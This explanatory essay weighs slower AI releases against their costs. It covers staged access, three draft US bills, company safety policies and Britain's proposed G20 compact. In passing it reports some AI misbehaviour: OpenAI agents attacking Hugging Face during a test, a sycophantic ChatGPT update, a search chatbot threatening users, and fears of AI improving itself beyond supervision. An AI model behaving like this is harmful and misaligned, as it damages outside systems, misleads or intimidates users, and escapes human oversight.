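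AI's progress since the essay has tested other parts of it. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined the main writers of *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid progress, in listing what they agreed on. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, as it largely has. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. High test scores therefore do not refute the essay, which is about how AI is used. METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research is harder to reconcile with the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which progress suddenly accelerates. But faster AI research does not by itself make schools or banks change faster.

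### The case for evidence before scale

Supporters of precaution point out that some releases cannot be undone. A company can restore an old model within a day, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded, and a teenager who has spent a year mostly with a chatbot cannot get that year back. Learning about a permanent effect after it has happened helps only later users.

A simple calculation can show whether this justifies a delay. Suppose a new model would bring society benefits worth 10 a month, so a six-month trial before release would forgo 60. There is a 10% chance that the model does permanent harm worth 1,000. If the trial would detect such harm 80% of the time, and the company would then fix the fault, the trial prevents an average loss of 10% × 80% × 1,000 = 80. This is more than the 60 forgone, so the delay is worthwhile.

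Now suppose that a company which found the harm after release could still repair half the damage. The trial then saves only 40, and the delay is no longer worthwhile. Nor is it worthwhile if the harm is permanent but the trial would detect it only one time in five, since the trial then saves 20. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why irreversibility alone does not justify waiting, since the trial must also be good at finding the harm. A longer run of the A/B test that OpenAI used in April 2025 would not have met that condition.

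In American politics, arguments for precaution usually concern catastrophes more than gradual social change. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, signed a letter to the Senate with organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that month, unveiling a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

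The main difficulty with slowing releases is that delay also harms people. Security teams that wait six months for a better tool leave flaws unrepaired in the meantime, and patients wait longer for any treatments a model might have helped discover. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly because limits on who may build it would concentrate power in a few firms.

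A moderate supporter of precaution can accept this and ask for evidence in proportion to the risk. A cheaper version of a familiar model might need very little, while a companion designed for teenagers, or an open model that nobody can withdraw, would need much more. This position is hard to fault in principle, but somebody still has to decide which releases are risky before the evidence exists.

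### The case that somebody knew

A fourth group objects to the word "unintended" because it can make a choice sound like an accident. Selinger, in *Move Slow and Upgrade*, gives the example of the Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible that imploded in 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing everyone aboard. Its builder, Stockton Rush, had received warnings of the danger long before its first trip there.

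*How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 paper by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, traces the problem to the industry's goals. Many developers aim to build autonomous systems that outperform people, and they measure success by how well a machine reproduces human abilities. If a company sets out to build a substitute for human workers, it is foreseeable that employers will need fewer of them. Siddarth and colleagues argue that the industry's goal is unproductive and concentrates power in an engineering elite. They would put more money into systems that help people think and work together, and cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as successes.

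The argument succeeds only if developers had a real alternative and knew enough to expect the result. There is some evidence of both. The Stanford payroll data suggest that young people's jobs suffer less where AI helps workers than where it takes over whole tasks. Some OpenAI employees were already discussing sycophancy before the April update was released, and the company chose that version partly because users came back to it more often.

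Hindsight weakens this case, however, because it makes harms seem more predictable than they were. So many people have warned about AI that almost any harm that occurs will match an earlier warning. Experts also predict effects less accurately than they later remember. Most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann polled wrongly predicted how chatbots would affect people's opinions, and specialists badly underestimated the number of new software flaws in 2026.

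It is best to judge companies by records made before a release, not by what people recall afterwards. If a manager overruled a tester's concern, the company knowingly took a risk. If a competent inquiry before the release found nothing, blame is much harder to justify. Slowing a release does not help when a company already has a warning and prefers to ignore it. Letting testers stop a release, or making the company pay for the harm, is more likely to work.

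### What each proposal would delay

Three serious bills to regulate the most advanced models were before the US Congress or in draft by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills has become law, and they would leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with staged access, which companies already practise, and Britain's plan for an international agreement.

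| Proposal | What would have to wait | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Wide release, until a smaller group has used the model | Voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Release, until the developer has approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Release and internal use, until government evaluators have tested the model; possibly the growth of abilities too | Discussion draft |
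| FRONTIER Act | Nothing as a rule, though emergency orders could stop a model | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing specified so far | British proposal for the G20 |

#### Staged access

Staged access lets a company learn from how people use a model while limiting how many people a mistake can affect. The release of GPT-2 was an early example, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which is for finding software flaws, is a recent one.

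Larger stages of a release are more likely to reveal rare harms. Suppose a new chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. A trial with 50,000 people would include about five cases on average, with less than a 1% chance of including none. If the company released the chatbot to 500 million people without a trial, about 50,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

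This assumes that the harm appears during the trial and that somebody recognises it. If the harm also has other causes, as depression does, researchers would need a comparison group. A short trial will miss slow effects however many users it includes, so the company would still need to keep some users on the old version after the wide release.

Staging can also fail to protect outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release at all.

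#### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in September that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he singled out the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

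The bill would require developers of advanced models to obtain a licence before release. Independent verification organisations, not the government, would evaluate the models. Licensing already had some support in the industry in 2023, when OpenAI openly backed it for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Licensing would change less than it seems to, because the Trump administration already stops some releases. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes this as a regular practice based on unspecified criteria. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise it. They also report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The best argument for the bill may therefore be that developers could prepare for known criteria and the public could see whether officials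 apply them fairly, which has little to do with speed.

The delay caused by mandatory testing would depend on the testing body's capacity. Many developers already submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that mandatory testing would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

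At the rate Mills counted, developers release about 30 leading models a year. If a team needed four weeks for each, it could examine 12 or 13 a year, so the regulator would need at least three teams, even without reviewing minor updates. That is affordable. With fewer teams, the regulator would have to let a backlog grow or approve models hastily. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that because there are only about five leading laboratories, the government could probably test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

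#### Limits on the growth of abilities

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, argued for precaution when the outline appeared, saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) described the proposal as a minimum, to which states could add stronger protections.

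Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would partly address the foreseeability objection, since a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it meant no harm.

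The draft is also the first of these bills to address the pace of development directly. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on computing power and limits on capabilities would both be hard to apply. If a company may only double its computing power each year, but its researchers find methods that get three times as much out of every calculation, its effective computing power still grows sixfold. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but needs a reliable measure of them, and METR has found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

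A limit on capabilities would also do little about several of the effects that concern regulators. For example, a cap would hardly have affected Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which was barely more capable than the model before it. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users changed its manner far more than its abilities. Such limits make more sense as protection against AI that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it.

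The draft's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. At the rate Mills observed, developers would release about 45 more leading models in the meantime.

#### Transparency with an emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsor is Representative Lori Trahan, relies mainly on disclosure and audits and sets no binding federal safety standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the July 2026 version, which uses the same computing threshold as the California and New York laws. A developer must publish a report on the capabilities, intended uses and risks of each new or substantially modified model before or when it deploys the model. Large developers must also undergo a yearly audit.

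The strictest duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

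The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These safeguards make it hard for an official to stop a product arbitrarily, but they also limit the power to emergencies.

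As in those two states, a catastrophic risk must involve mass casualties or enormous damage in a single incident, so a chatbot that made fifty million people slightly lonelier would not count. The July version would also have stopped states from adding certain safety duties, but Trahan has since revised it to leave stronger state laws in place.

Its reports could still help researchers study social effects by giving them a dated public record of model changes. Much would depend on how the regulator defines a "substantial" modification, which it would have to do within 180 days. The same question arises under China's rules on chatbots and the EU's code.

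### Why firms rarely wait alone

A company that delays a release on its own loses customers to its competitors. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to test a model for another month. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. But each does better by releasing now, whatever the other decides, so both release without gaining an advantage. Both might have preferred a rule that made them wait.

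Companies have been open about this pressure. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race had begun and the company would move fast. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recounts that the search engine's chatbot was soon threatening users.

Safety policies were supposed to counteract the race. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies usually set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a company will adopt once a model reaches them. Anthropic's went further than most because the company promised to pause if it could not make a more dangerous model safe enough.

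In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that the developer that stopped would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company replaced the commitments with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

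The change was less sudden than it looked, because an earlier version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without adopting them. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* called that provision worrisome but accepted that the company's stance might be understandable. A promise gives little protection if it lapses when competitors misbehave, because their behaviour is the reason for having it.

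Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company out of five would slow the field only a little. By the same reasoning, it should support rules that bind all its competitors, but critics doubt that it has done so. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

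Even the original commitment would have done little to limit most social effects, because the thresholds in such policies concern weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. No company has promised to pause over social effects such as its chatbot making people lonely or employers no longer hiring trainees.

### The Manchester Compact

National laws do not solve the same problem between countries, because a government that slows its own companies may fear that other governments will not slow theirs. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan on 30 November 2026 and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

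The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

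The second and third principles would help monitor social effects if countries defined incidents broadly enough. None of the four mentions the pace of releases, and the announcement does not explain how anyone would enforce them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards should show how much the principles would require in practice.

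Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. A common standard would reduce each country's fear of falling behind. But slow negotiations could become a reason to postpone domestic rules, such as better incident reporting, that Britain could adopt alone.

The negotiation may well be slow. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a report by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Governments would probably find it easiest to agree on sharing incident reports, because no country would lose its lead by doing so. Agreeing to slow development would be much harder, because each government would need a way to check that the others were complying.
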